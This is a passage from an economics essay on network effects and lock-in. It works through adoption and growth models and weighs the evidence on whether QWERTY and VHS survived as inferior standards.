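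*Coordination and Lock-In* gives the example of DVD players, which for years could not record. They could still succeed on their other advantages because many households were willing to own a videocassette recorder as well. An incumbent can try to restore its protection through exclusive contracts that forbid customers or suppliers to deal with a rival, which is why the economist Carl Shapiro considers these contracts especially threatening in network markets.

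Compatibility removes all of the network's protection, because users can reach the same people or run the same software from either product. An adapter removes part of it. If the adapter preserves three-quarters of the network benefit, a user who switches loses only $5 of that benefit, so the incumbent can be worse by up to $8 and still keep the user. An adapter that also converts the user's old files reduces the switching cost.

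In Katz and Shapiro's 1985 model, firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, while firms with small networks or weak reputations tend to favour it. If the incumbent has 100 users and the rival has 10, connecting them is worth $2 to each of the incumbent's users and $20 to each of the rival's. WordPerfect sought compatibility with WordStar when WordStar was the dominant word processor, then resisted compatibility with its own challengers after taking the lead. A dominant firm can often block an adapter by keeping its interface secret, changing it frequently or enforcing its intellectual property. How much overhead it can carry may therefore depend on whether the law allows these tactics.

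Small local networks also reduce the protection. If a user cares about only 10 of the 100 others, at $0.20 each, the limit falls from $23 to $5. Those ten may well be worth more to the user. If they are close colleagues worth $2 each, the total is $20 again, and a user who expects to move alone still needs a gap of $23. But eleven colleagues can easily agree to move together, and then the incumbent is protected only up to $3.

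### Waiting for a chance departure

Users sometimes leave for reasons that have little to do with price or quality, such as curiosity or a mistake. If enough of them happen to leave at once, the rest have a reason to follow. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) adds such chance departures, called mutations, to a model in which a population otherwise moves towards whichever choice is currently doing better. Peyton Young published a related model of conventions in the same year.

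In these models, the convention that lasts is the one that takes more simultaneous departures to end. With the example's $8 gap, 38 of the 100 other users must leave the incumbent before the next one will follow. Once everyone is on the rival, 78 would have to return to bring the incumbent back. If chance departures are rare, the population will therefore spend nearly all of the very long run with the leaner rival.

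Chance departures can take an extremely long time to end a convention. Suppose it ends only if m particular users all depart in the same period, each independently with probability e. The chance of this in any one period is e^m, so the average wait is 1/e^m periods. With e = 0.1 and m = 5, that is 100,000 periods. In the example with 100 other users, departures by any 38 of them would be enough, but the average wait is still about ten trillion periods. Accidents of this kind are therefore little threat to an incumbent with a large, well-connected network.

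The wait is shorter if departures come in bursts. If e is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15 in each period, its average is still 0.1, but the wait for five departures falls from 100,000 periods to about 26,000. Tieman and Houba (1998), in *A Note on Varying Mutation Rates in 2 × 2 Coordination Games*, show that a model with a fixed rate underestimates the time a population spends in the convention that is easier to leave. Bursts speed up movement in both directions, but most in the direction that requires more people to move at once. In the example, users would therefore return to the costly incumbent more often than the fixed rate implies. Dissatisfaction also shortens the wait. If users of a costly product are twice as likely to experiment, so that e is 0.2, the wait for five departures is 3,125 periods.

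Local interaction shortens the wait far more. Suppose 100 users sit in a ring and each cares only about the two people next to them, who are worth $10 each. The total network benefit is still $20 and the gap is still $8. A user with one neighbour on each product gets the same network benefit from both, so the gap outweighs the $3 switching cost and the user moves to the rival. Two adjacent users who leave by chance in the same period are enough to start a cascade. Each gives the other a reason to stay with the rival, and the people on either side follow in the next period. With e = 0.1, such a pair will usually appear within two or three periods, and the rest of the ring can follow in about fifty more.

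## When do increasing returns speed up selection instead?

Increasing returns are most likely to work against a costly technology while it is still competing for users, because it does not yet have a large network to protect it.

### A walk that leans towards the cheaper technology

In Arthur's adoption model, the extra cost of technology A changed the lead A needed, but R buyers, who prefer A, and S buyers, who prefer B, still arrived equally often. Arthur notes that the lead drifts if one type is more common. A's extra cost could easily make S buyers more common, since a cheaper product wins over people with no strong preference. Suppose that, as a result, only 45 percent of new buyers are R and 55 percent are S.

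Without increasing returns, A would keep 45 percent of the market indefinitely. With them, A's position is again like a gambler's, but the coin is now biased. Each extra dollar raises the gambler's chance of success by 55/45, or 11/9, times as much as the dollar before, instead of by the same amount. Adding up these steps gives the chance of reaching N dollars from i dollars:

((11/9)^i − 1) / ((11/9)^N − 1).

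The buyers' preference is again g = 10 and the extra cost is again c = 2. A loses the market if it falls 8/r adopters behind and wins it if it gets 12/r ahead, so i = 8/r and N = 20/r.

| Value of each earlier adopter, r | Chance that A wins | Average adoptions until lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 21 |
| 1 | 7% | 65 |
| 0.1 | less than one in a billion | 800 |

Stronger feedback settles the market sooner but makes the cheaper technology less likely to win. At r = 2, A needs a lead of only six adopters, which it can easily get by luck. At r = 0.1, it needs a lead of 120, which takes enough purchases for its higher cost to affect the outcome. In the version without drift, A's chance of winning was about 40 percent at either strength.

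The drift also makes a head start worth much less. At r = 0.1, a head start of 60 adopters gives A a 70 percent chance of winning without the drift, but only about six chances in a million with it. A needs a lead of about 117 to have an even chance, and 120 would make it safe. With weak feedback, then, a lead barely helps A unless it is almost large enough to end the contest. At r = 2, though, a lead of only three adopters brings A's chance to 48 percent.

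### Feedback and differences among buyers

*Competing Technologies, Technological Monopolies and the Rate of Convergence* (Bassanini and Dosi, 1999) shows that unlimited increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for a monopoly. The outcome depends on how strong the returns are relative to the differences among adopters. In Arthur's model, all R buyers stop buying A at the same point. If some were much more attached to A than others, they might keep buying it after the rest had stopped.

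A worked example shows what this means for a costly technology. Suppose buyers' preferences range evenly from $10 in favour of B to $10 in favour of A, before they consider A's extra cost of $2. A network that included everyone would be worth v dollars to each buyer, and a network with half the users would be worth half as much. If A's current share is x, a new buyer chooses A when

preference for A + v(2x − 1) > 2.

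At an even split, the effects of the two networks cancel out, so 40 percent of new buyers choose A whatever v is. What happens after that depends on v.

| Value of a full network, v | A's final share from an even split | Can an early lead save A? |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | No, the share returns to 40% |
| $5 | 30% | No, it returns to 30% |
| $7.50 | 10% | No, it returns to 10% |
| $10 | 0 | No |
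| $15 | 0 | Yes, above 70% of the market |
| $20 | 0 | Yes, above 60% of the market |

Moderate feedback is the worst case for A. When v is between $8 and $12, the network matters too much for A to survive on its most devoted buyers, but too little to offset A's higher cost even if A holds the whole market. Above $12, a large enough lead protects A, and the lead it needs shrinks as v rises.

But stronger feedback makes A's defeat faster if A has no lead. From an even split, total adoptions must grow about 55-fold before A's share falls to 10 percent when v is $10, but only ninefold when v is $20. These multiples are large because nobody in the example replaces an old purchase. With replacement, A's share would fall faster.

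The equations in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* imply that changes in market share depend on the market's proportional growth rather than the number of new adopters. The same change in shares takes 8,000 more adopters in a market of 1,000 and eight million more in a market of a million. Two markets can therefore have identical shares while the younger one is much more open to change.

A shared market also takes longer to reach its final shares than a monopoly does. When every new buyer chooses the winner, the loser's share halves each time the market doubles. With v at $7.50, by contrast, A's share moves toward 10 percent, but adoptions must grow 256-fold before it falls from 50 percent to 20 percent. The shift is slower because current shares influence new buyers, whose choices partly reproduce any gap between the current and final shares.

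Bassanini and Dosi (1998) conclude in *Competing Technologies, International Diffusion and the Rate of Convergence* that markets usually converge to sharing so slowly that conditions change before they get there. They therefore expect stable monopolies to be more common than stable sharing in markets that combine increasing returns with rapid technological change. A costly technology that appears to have a lasting niche may still be declining.

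With increasing returns, different countries can end up with different monopolies. If adoption at home matters much more to buyers than adoption abroad, each country can settle on its own standard, as with the French AZERTY keyboard and QWERTY. If foreign adoption matters enough, one standard spreads everywhere, as VHS did in video recording. A costly technology might dominate one country for a long time in the first case, but its national lead would protect it less in the second.

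### Competitors that are already growing

Buyers in these examples arrive one at a time. If the competitors are large and already growing, chance matters less, and a simple growth law shows whether the leaner one must win. Suppose a competitor of size x grows at the rate

k·x^p,

where k measures how well it turns its present size into growth, and p measures how strongly growth depends on size. Growth per unit of size is k·x^(p − 1). A competitor's share rises if this figure is higher than its rival's.

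If p is below 1, growth per unit falls as a competitor gets larger, so the smaller one has an advantage. Meszéna and Szathmáry (2001), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators*, describe artificial molecules that grow this way, with p close to one half. Each new copy tends to stick to the molecule it was copied from, and neither can be copied again until they separate. A common type therefore inhibits itself more than a rare one does. Szathmáry called this result "survival of everybody" in 1991. With p = 0.5, a competitor whose k is 10 percent lower settles at 81 percent of its rival's size, or about 45 percent of the total.

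This protection depends on each type inhibiting mainly itself. Meszéna and Szathmáry find that if different types stick to each other as readily as to their own kind, they no longer coexist and the fitter type wins. Likewise, a costly firm should benefit if its rival's growth raises only the rival's costs, but not if it raises the price of an input both firms use.

At p = 1, each competitor grows exponentially at its own rate k, so the one with the higher k wins from any starting size. Eigen and Schuster (1982), in *Stages of Emerging Life*, include selection through self-replication among five principles of life's early organisation. Castaldi and Dosi, in *The Grip of History and the Scope for Novelty*, set out a similar equation that economists use for firms, in which a type's share grows if its fitness is above the average and shrinks if it is below. An incumbent's lead therefore only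 delays its rival's win. If the incumbent grows at 45 percent a year and the rival at 50 percent, both compounded continuously, a tenfold lead lasts 46 years.

Above p = 1, growth per unit rises with size, so the more common competitor can win despite a lower k. *The Hypercycle* (Eigen and Schuster, 1978) analyses a chemical network that can grow this way. A hypercycle is a ring of self-replicating molecules in which each kind helps the next copy itself. Copying requires two molecules to meet, so growth rises roughly with the square of their concentration. Once one hypercycle is common, a slightly better newcomer usually cannot displace it, so biologists call this "once-for-ever" selection.

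To find the lead that an incumbent needs, compare the two growth rates per unit. The incumbent's share rises if

k₁·x₁^(p − 1) > k₂·x₂^(p − 1),

which means that its size relative to the rival's must satisfy

x₁/x₂ > (k₂/k₁)^(1/(p − 1)).

| p | Lead needed if k is 10% lower | Lead needed if k is 40% lower |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.11 times the rival's size | 1.67 times |
| 1.5 | 1.23 times | 2.78 times |
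| 1.1 | 2.87 times | 165 times |
| 1 | no lead is enough | no lead is enough |

The second column matters because a small overhead can reduce growth a lot. A firm with $100 of sales and $80 of costs has $20 to reinvest. An overhead of 10 percent of its costs takes $8 of that, leaving $12. If growth depends on reinvested profit, k falls by 40 percent. An incumbent with outside investors would lose less growth.

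Increasing returns speed up a costly incumbent's defeat when its lead is too small to protect it. Suppose the incumbent and a leaner rival each start with half of a market of fixed size, with initial growth rates of 90 and 100 percent a year, respectively, before they crowd each other out. The incumbent takes about 22 years to fall to a 10 percent share at p = 1, but only about 3.4 years at p = 2. If it had started with 55 percent, it would have won at p = 2, because it needs 1.11 times its rival's share, or 52.6 percent of the market.

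Gottfried and Grosskinsky consider the version where customers choose at random, with probabilities proportional to k·x^p. Their condition for predicting the winner requires the same lead when the market is already large, but in a small market a run of luck can overturn that lead. For two equally attractive products with p = 2, one of the results they review implies that a lead of about 95 customers in a market of 10,000 gives a 95 percent chance of winning.

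They also show that if attractiveness grows exponentially with the number of customers, a fixed difference in k stops mattering in a large market, and almost any lead in share decides the contest. Feedback that strong seems unlikely to last long in a real market. Even when p is only modestly above 1, growth must eventually run into limits on customers or inputs, and if p then falls to 1 or below, the incumbent loses its protection.

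### Competing for the whole market

Economists have concluded by a different route that increasing returns sharpen selection. Harold Demsetz argued in 1968 that a market with room for only one supplier can still be competitive if firms bid against each other for the right to serve it. In the earlier example of two software sellers and twenty million buyers, serving everyone costs the lean seller $5.50 a copy and the costly seller, with its $1 overhead, $6.50. The lean seller can bid just under $6.50 and take every customer, so the costly seller loses the whole market because of its overhead.

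When the contract comes up for renewal, however, a costly seller that somehow won the first time has an advantage. It has already spent its $50 million up front and can stay in business at any price above $4, the cost of one more copy. A newcomer still has to recover its up-front spending, so it needs $5.50. The incumbent could carry an overhead of up to $2.50 a copy before the newcomer could underbid it, and switching costs would raise that limit. Competition for the market therefore keeps costs down best before anyone has built anything, and when buyers decide together, as a city does when it awards a contract. Separate buyers would have to predict which seller the others will choose.

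In a 1981 analysis of superstars' incomes, Sherwin Rosen explained how small differences in talent can bring large differences in reward. Audiences don't regard several mediocre performances as a substitute for one excellent one, and recordings let the best performer reach a huge audience at little extra cost. Software has similar economics. Suppose buyers value a lean company's app at $10 and a costly rival's at $9.90, and extra copies cost nothing. Even if the costly company cuts its price to zero, the lean one can charge nine cents and win every buyer, though buyers value its app only about 1 percent more.

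Each buyer in this example gains by choosing the lean company even if no one else does, so buyers need no foresight and the company needs no minimum size. But buyers have to notice the difference, and a switching cost of more than ten cents would keep the costly company's existing users from leaving. Rosen's mechanism is therefore most dangerous to a costly firm in a new or fast-growing market. Overhead that the firm pays out of profit, without raising its price or reducing quality, doesn't trigger the mechanism.

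### One monopoly after another

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that some markets produce one big winner at a time, but they doubt that the winner is safe. In *Dismal Science Fictions*, they object that theories of an insurmountable head start omit important features of real markets. A press column on the Independent Institute's website reports that they regard Microsoft as a "serial monopolist", which holds its market only by constantly defending it. When a better product appears, the feedback that supported the old leader can help the new one replace it quickly.

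Paddy Barwise is less encouraging about challengers in the same industry, arguing in *Why tech markets are winner-take-all* that dominant technology companies can be "eclipsed but not displaced". IBM, for example, still dominates mainframes, although much larger computer markets have grown alongside them. If this is the usual pattern, a costly incumbent could keep its original market for decades while losing most of its importance.

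Under the growth law, a small challenger can displace the incumbent only if its k exceeds the incumbent's by a factor of (x₁/x₂)^(p − 1). Against an incumbent ten times its size, a 26 percent advantage in k is enough at p = 1.1, but the challenger's k must be 3.2 times the incumbent's at p = 1.5 and ten times at p = 2. Successive monopolies are therefore plausible where feedback is weak, or where something other than gradual growth lifts the challenger above the critical size.

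Expectations can speed up selection without any initial advantage in size. In *Competing technologies and market dominance*, Fontana (2008) studies the standards battle that Fast Ethernet won in local area networks, which connect computers within a building. Enough buyers consistently doubted the early technology's future to cancel its head start. New groups of buyers with particular applications in mind then weakened it further, especially where they already knew the competing version well.

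Low switching costs would also help a challenger, but they make a contest for the whole market less likely. *Winners take some* (2013) observes that winner-take-all battles such as VHS against Betamax and Blu-ray against HD-DVD involved incompatible formats that people could not easily convert. That incompatibility made the contests decisive, but it would also have made it expensive to leave the winner later.

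A radical innovation can bring a challenger close to the critical size. Castaldi and Dosi count such innovations among the main historical forces that undo lock-in. Even a small overhead can then decide the outcome. Suppose p is 1.5, the incumbent is ten times larger, and a new technology gives the challenger three times the incumbent's k. The challenger needs 3.16 times to win, so an incumbent without an overhead would survive. An overhead that lowered the incumbent's k by 6 percent would raise the challenger's advantage to 3.19 times, and the incumbent would lose.

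## Is the QWERTY keyboard an inferior standard that survived?

In the growth-law example, an overhead of 6 percent was enough to make an incumbent lose its market. Economists looking for a real inferior standard that survived have most often pointed to the QWERTY keyboard. It has outlasted the typewriter it was designed for, but there is still dispute over whether it is worse than its rivals and, if so, by how much.

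### David's account

The layout began with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a patent on a "Type Writer" in 1867. Pressing a key swung a metal typebar up against the underside of the paper. If the typist pressed two keys in quick succession, the bars could clash and jam, and the typist could not see the damage without lifting the carriage. According to David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, Sholes spent about six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to reduce these clashes. The arms maker E. Remington and Sons took over production in 1873 and made the last changes to the layout.

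QWERTY's early lead was small. The typewriter cost $125, the business nearly went bankrupt, and at the start of the 1880s there were probably only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rivals were already finding ways to avoid typebar clashes or to do without typebars. Two rivals, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, used an "Ideal" keyboard whose ten home-row letters are enough to spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

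David attributes QWERTY's survival to touch typing, in which the typist memorises the positions of the keys. Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s and used Remington's QWERTY layout from the start. More QWERTY machines in offices made QWERTY training more useful, and more trained typists made the machines a better purchase. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the new skill to another firm. Manufacturers could by then change keyboards cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

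This explains why one layout won, but not why it was the wrong one. To argue that QWERTY was inferior, David compared it with a layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented with W. L. Dealey in the 1930s. Dvorak complained, Time magazine reported, that QWERTY gave the left hand 47 percent more work than the right. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which faster typing on Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. He also quoted an Apple advertisement that promised typing 20 to 40 percent faster. He concluded that competition had driven the industry to standardise too early on "the wrong system".

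### What the typing tests measured

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They had trouble finding the Navy study, which libraries did not have, until a copy turned up at Dvorak International. They describe its contents in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996).

The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards for two hours a day. Their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours, a gain of 75 percent. Another 18 typists received further training on QWERTY, and their speed rose by 28 percent from 29 words a minute. If a typist produces nothing during 83 hours of training and then works 75 percent faster, she makes up the lost output after about 111 hours, or 14 eight-hour days, which is close to the ten days that David quoted.

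But the two groups were not comparable. The report doesn't explain how the Navy chose either one. The Dvorak group typed slowly for people of their measured intelligence and dexterity, so they might have improved a lot with any training. They also had newly overhauled machines, and nobody knows whether the QWERTY group did.

The Navy also measured the two gains differently. It compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, but the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group, which hid some of the early improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. The true gain may have been around 50 percent, which would reduce Dvorak's lead from 47 percentage points to about 25. The choice of typists might explain even that difference.

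Dvorak had an interest in the experiment's result because he owned the patent on his keyboard. He was also the Navy's leading expert on time and motion studies during the war, and Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, reported that Dvorak had conducted the experiment himself.

Strong ran his own test for the US government's General Services Administration, published in 1956. He retrained ten government typists on Dvorak for four hours a day, and they needed well over 25 days, or 100 hours, to regain their old speeds. *The Dvorak Keyboard* reports that typists in the Navy study had needed an average of only 52 hours. Strong then continued the Dvorak training and gave ten QWERTY typists of similar skill parallel training on QWERTY. The QWERTY group improved faster. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports that the Dvorak typists were also less accurate.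 Strong advised the government not to switch to Dvorak.

Strong's experiment reflects the choice an employer faces, because money for retraining could instead pay for more practice on the existing layout. It is much less informative about beginners, because all twenty typists already knew QWERTY and old habits may have slowed the ten who switched. The groups were also so small that differences between individuals could hide a real difference of a few percent between the layouts.

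Later tests gave similar retraining times. In 1973, six typists at Western Electric were 2.6 percent faster on Dvorak than on QWERTY after 104 hours of training. In a 1978 study at Oregon State University, typists had regained at most 97.6 percent of their QWERTY speed after 100 hours. Neither study gave a comparison group the same amount of QWERTY practice, so even the 2.6 percent gain may overstate Dvorak's advantage.

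The evidence on beginners is weaker. Time magazine reported teachers' claims that children at the University of Chicago's school learned typing twice as fast on Dvorak. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that Dvorak's own studies compared such pupils with students in ordinary high schools, who differed in age and ability and took different tests.

Ergonomic studies, some of which analyse hand and finger movements, suggest a much smaller advantage for Dvorak. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, lists three estimates that Liebowitz and Margolis had cited, which put Dvorak ahead by 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent. They saw no clear advantage in these figures. Kay replied that competition normally rewards small advantages too, so something must have blocked a layout that was even 2.3 percent faster. His argument depends on the advantage being real, which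 Strong's results put in doubt.

### Was QWERTY the best layout for its first machine?

Liebowitz and Margolis also question whether QWERTY won by luck. The popular story credits its success to a typing contest in Cincinnati in July 1888, where Frank McGurrin, a stenographer who happened to use a QWERTY Remington, beat a rival on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. In this story, McGurrin was the only touch typist of his day.

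Newspapers of the time show a more open competition. McGurrin won a New York contest a few weeks later at 95.8 words a minute, but May Orr reached 95.2 and M. Grant 93.8. In February 1889, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, and a colleague typed 129 blindfolded. These results show that fast typists used other keyboards and that buyers could read about them, but they can't be used to rank the layouts because the typists, texts and machines all differed.

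Liebowitz and Margolis add that most offices buying typewriters in the 1880s and 1890s had no typists yet, so a better layout had a fair chance. Manufacturers ran placement services for typists, so a company with a new keyboard could supply trained typists along with its machines.

Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, found a technical reason for QWERTY's success. The typebars hung in a ring, and neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam. Numbers and punctuation marks could separate some letters, but there were too few to separate all 26. Sholes seems to have put letters that rarely occur together in English, such as F and V, side by side.

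Kay counted how often typing Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* would make neighbouring typebars strike in succession. He used the ring of typebars from the Remington No. 7, an 1896 model, and assumed that other keyboard layouts would be connected to it in the same way.

| Layout | Risky letter pairs in the novel | One pair in every |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 158 | 860 words |
| Dvorak | 5,099 | 27 words |
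| Alphabetical | 9,649 | 14 words |

On that machine, Dvorak's layout would have produced about 32 times as many chances of a jam as QWERTY. The counts do not measure actual jams, and an engineer who preferred Dvorak's layout might have connected the keys to the type bars differently. Still, the gap is so large that QWERTY's early success no longer looks like an accident.

Foreign keyboards support the same explanation. The Italian, French and German versions each move a few letters, and Kay finds that the changes put letters next to each other that rarely form pairs in the keyboard's own language. In one Italian novel, the four pairs that distinguish the Italian layout from QWERTY occur three times, while the corresponding QWERTY pairs occur 3,375 times.

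Spain and Latin America used QWERTY without such a change, although it suited Spanish badly. In a Spanish novel, the QWERTY pairs occur 1,330 times and the Italian pairs occur once. Kay suggests that manufacturers thought the Spanish-speaking market was too small to justify a separate version. This may be a clearer case than Dvorak's of an unsuitable standard surviving, because a better arrangement was already on sale in another country.

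QWERTY was the best layout for the first machine, but not for later ones. In 1897 Underwood introduced a typewriter whose bars struck the front of the paper, so typists could see their work. QWERTY lost its advantage because the bars were arranged differently. Kay reports that Dvorak's layout would have jammed less on such machines. Manufacturers kept QWERTY anyway, and jams continued until IBM replaced the typebars with a rotating ball in the early 1960s. This fits the pattern that Arthur thought most common, in which a technology gains its lead under early conditions and keeps it after they change.

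Galbraith and Kay (2025) make the stronger claim that QWERTY was part of a deliberate strategy to protect intellectual property. An 1878 patent shows the layout in a drawing but doesn't claim it as an invention. In their view, the drawing stopped anyone else from patenting the layout, while the rule behind it remained secret. A competitor who didn't know the rule could not easily design an equally good keyboard.

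Their evidence for this strategy is mostly indirect. They examined about 600 letters and other documents belonging to Sholes's partner James Densmore, found only a few minor references to keyboard design, and attribute this scarcity to secrecy. But the partners may have thought the layout unimportant. In an 1872 letter about changing the keyboard, Densmore wrote that "it makes but little or no difference", though he thought it better to have all the machines alike. However, Kay (2013), in *QWERTY and the search for optimality*, shows that one of the developers went on using the same design rule afterwards, so he evidently understood it.

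The letters do disprove the popular belief that Sholes wanted to slow typists down. He worried about speed for years, and in 1879 he thought nobody could type more than 30 words a minute on the machine if each key had to go all the way down.

Galbraith and Kay also argue that QWERTY is efficient for modern typing. Typists are usually faster when successive letters use different hands. On QWERTY this happens for six of the ten most common letter pairs and four of the five most common three-letter sequences, a better result than they found for Dvorak. But fifteen sequences are a small sample of English, and hand alternation is only one influence on speed. Galbraith and Kay also cite an analysis of finger movements in which Dvorak might be slightly more efficient overall.

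### Does a mistake have to be avoidable?

The dispute is also about what counts as a market failure. Liebowitz and Margolis count only third-degree path dependence as one, because in the other two degrees nobody could have done better with the knowledge and alternatives available. *An Overview of Path Dependence* (Margolis and Liebowitz, 1997) calls a third-degree error "remediable", a term taken from the economist Oliver Williamson, who argued that critics of a market should have to name a policy whose benefits exceed its costs, including the cost of running it.

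Liebowitz and Margolis read David's 1985 article as a third-degree claim. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, everyone could have gained by switching keyboards. David blamed "decentralized decision making" for the failure to switch. Employers would also have been ignoring an investment that, by Liebowitz and Margolis's calculation, would have repaid itself at least 23 times in a year.

David (1997) rejected the framework in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, judging the three degrees to be of limited use to historians and misleading about policy. David (2000) argues in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* that if everyone would gain from a change, even after paying all the costs of negotiating and carrying it out, rational people would soon make it. Situations that meet the third-degree test should therefore be extremely rare.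 Their rarity follows largely from the definition, so it is little evidence of how well markets choose.

He also objects that Liebowitz and Margolis overlook Williamson's distinction between private and public remedies. A government might coordinate a change that private firms could not. And even if a change is too expensive now, people might have avoided that expense by choosing differently at the start. One of his examples is the "millennium bug", which left older software unable to handle dates after 1999. Repairing the programs was a sensible investment by the late 1990s, but earlier decisions had caused much of the expense.

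David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, argues that people who believe QWERTY is efficient should have to prove it, because standard theory gives no reason to expect the best outcome in a market with network effects. He says they should also add up the costs over QWERTY's whole history, including its years on manual typewriters. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David calls this test circular because it assumes that markets would correct any failure.

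David is right that QWERTY's survival does not prove it efficient. But he had called it the wrong system, a claim that also needs evidence, and he offered no new support for the Navy's figures. He regarded the keyboard as a minor illustration of path dependence and had declined invitations to debate its history.

McCloskey's question is stronger evidence against a large advantage than against a small one. A company that recovered its costs in ten days would lose little if some typists left within the year. But if retraining took 100 hours and produced a 5 percent gain, the company would need 2,000 hours of typing from each person to recover its costs, or about a year of full-time work. If a typist left sooner, the company would lose whatever it had not yet recovered, as David had argued in 1985.

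According to Galbraith and Kay, Liebowitz and Margolis maintained in *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement* (2013) that there was no persuasive evidence that QWERTY or other technical standards had caused market failures serious enough to justify strong policies. Kay also cites them as suggesting that people looking for harmful lock-in in markets may have looked in the wrong place. Their 1997 paper had already given a reason to look elsewhere, which is that someone can often profit by owning or promoting the better alternative in a market, but nobody can do this with a better form of government.

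### Would it pay to switch?

Liebowitz and Margolis consider staying with QWERTY efficient unless retraining would save more time than it takes, which depends on how much typing a person has left to do. If retraining takes 100 hours, during which the typist produces nothing, it is worthwhile only if the new keyboard's speed advantage is greater than 100 divided by the hours of typing ahead.

| Typist | Hours of typing ahead | Largest advantage not worth switching for |
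|---|---|---|
| Full-time for ten years | 20,000 | 0.5% |
| One hour each working day for ten years | 2,500 | 4% |
| Full-time for one year | 2,000 | 5% |
| Half an hour each working day for ten years | 1,250 | 8% |

These limits are probably too low, because Strong's typists needed over 100 hours just to regain their old speeds. The ergonomic estimates of 2.3 to 6.2 percent would not justify retraining for many ordinary users. But a career typist with ten years of full-time work ahead would gain the equivalent of 460 hours of typing from even a 2.3 percent advantage. Yet *Time* reported that manufacturers had sold only about 1,000 Dvorak machines by the time of the Chicago trial.

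Either Dvorak's advantage was not real, as Strong's experiment suggests, or typists could not count on finding Dvorak machines in their next jobs, as David's theory implies. If the second explanation is right, the network protected QWERTY from a better rival even among the people with most to gain from switching. The typing tests are too poor to show which explanation is right.

Whether staying with an old technology is efficient also depends on the alternative. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, an online reading list, says that staying because switching costs too much is individually rational but inefficient. That is correct compared with having chosen the better technology first. Compared with switching today, however, staying is efficient if the total cost of switching exceeds the total gain.

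Suppose that in 1895 beginners could have learned a layout 5 percent faster than QWERTY with no extra effort. Forty years later, a trained QWERTY typist with 1,250 hours of work left would lose 100 hours by switching and gain the equivalent of 62, so this typist should stay with QWERTY. Choosing QWERTY in 1895 would still have made everyone slower for forty years. Lock-in in Arthur's sense is consistent with both conclusions, since it means only that a small improvement no longer changes what people choose.

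Retraining costs cannot explain why beginners choose QWERTY, because they have nothing to unlearn. Beginners on typewriters still had to consider which machines employers owned, but computers removed most of that obstacle. David noted in 1985 that the Apple IIc had a built-in switch to the Dvorak layout. Users can now rearrange almost any computer keyboard with software. Galbraith and Kay regard QWERTY's continued dominance as perhaps the most compelling evidence that it does not depend on its history.

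QWERTY's survival is good evidence that it has no large disadvantage. If Dvorak made people 20 to 40 percent faster, far more beginners would probably have learned it over four decades. A disadvantage of a few percent is harder to rule out, because schools teach QWERTY, manufacturers print it on the keys, and people sometimes use each other's computers. Many users would also gain little from a slightly faster layout. Galbraith and Kay cite a 2018 study of 168,000 volunteers in which the largest group were slow, careful typists.

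The QWERTY case therefore shows at most that a standard can survive with a disadvantage of about 6 percent in typing speed, and the true disadvantage may be zero. For most employers, the cost difference is even smaller, because an office worker who types for a fifth of the day would save only a little over 1 percent of working time by typing 6 percent faster. The case also doesn't test Grove's rule that a rival must be ten times better, because no competing layout came close to that. A standard that survived with costs 20 or 40 percent above its rival's would be much stronger evidence that increasing returns can protect an expensive incumbent, but QWERTY has not been shown to be such a standard.

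## What do other standards, products and cities show?

Few cases involve a survivor that was clearly worse than its rival by a known amount and also have records of what kept it in place or eventually removed it. In several famous cases, the survivor was not clearly worse.

### Betamax and VHS

Sony's Betamax videocassette went on sale before JVC's VHS and still lost. Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, puts the head start at two years. Sony chose a cassette the size of a paperback that could record for one hour, while the larger VHS cassette could record for two. When Sony slowed the tape to reach two hours, VHS increased its recording time to four. The two systems were otherwise nearly identical.

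Liebowitz and Margolis collected substantial evidence that the surviving standard, VHS, was no worse for consumers than Betamax, although many people remember Betamax as having the better picture. Puffert, who usually defends the importance of path dependence, thinks they succeeded in showing this.

Increasing returns did matter in the contest between VHS and Betamax. Arthur had suggested that rental shops stocked more films in the format with more users, and that new buyers then chose the format with more films. Puffert reports that Michael Cusumano and colleagues confirmed this in 1992, but found that the rental market emerged only after VHS already had a strong lead. Rentals therefore explain why Sony eventually withdrew Betamax instead of keeping it as a minority format, but not how VHS got ahead.

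Cusumano and colleagues trace VHS's early lead to three decisions. JVC shared its format with several major competitors, while Sony had no major partner. The VHS group quickly built large manufacturing capacity. It also chose longer playing time over a more compact cassette, and early Betamax tapes could not hold a full American football game. Manufacturers and distributors then backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so. Puffert regards Betamax's short playing time as a temporary handicap that may have had permanent effects. Liebowitz replied in 2002 that VHS's larger cassette was a lasting advantage, because it allowed a faster tape speed, and so a better picture, for any given playing time.

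Betamax had little protection because few households owned any video recorder when VHS arrived. Its lead among existing users was large, but tiny compared with the number of people who had yet to buy.

### Railway gauges and coal wagons

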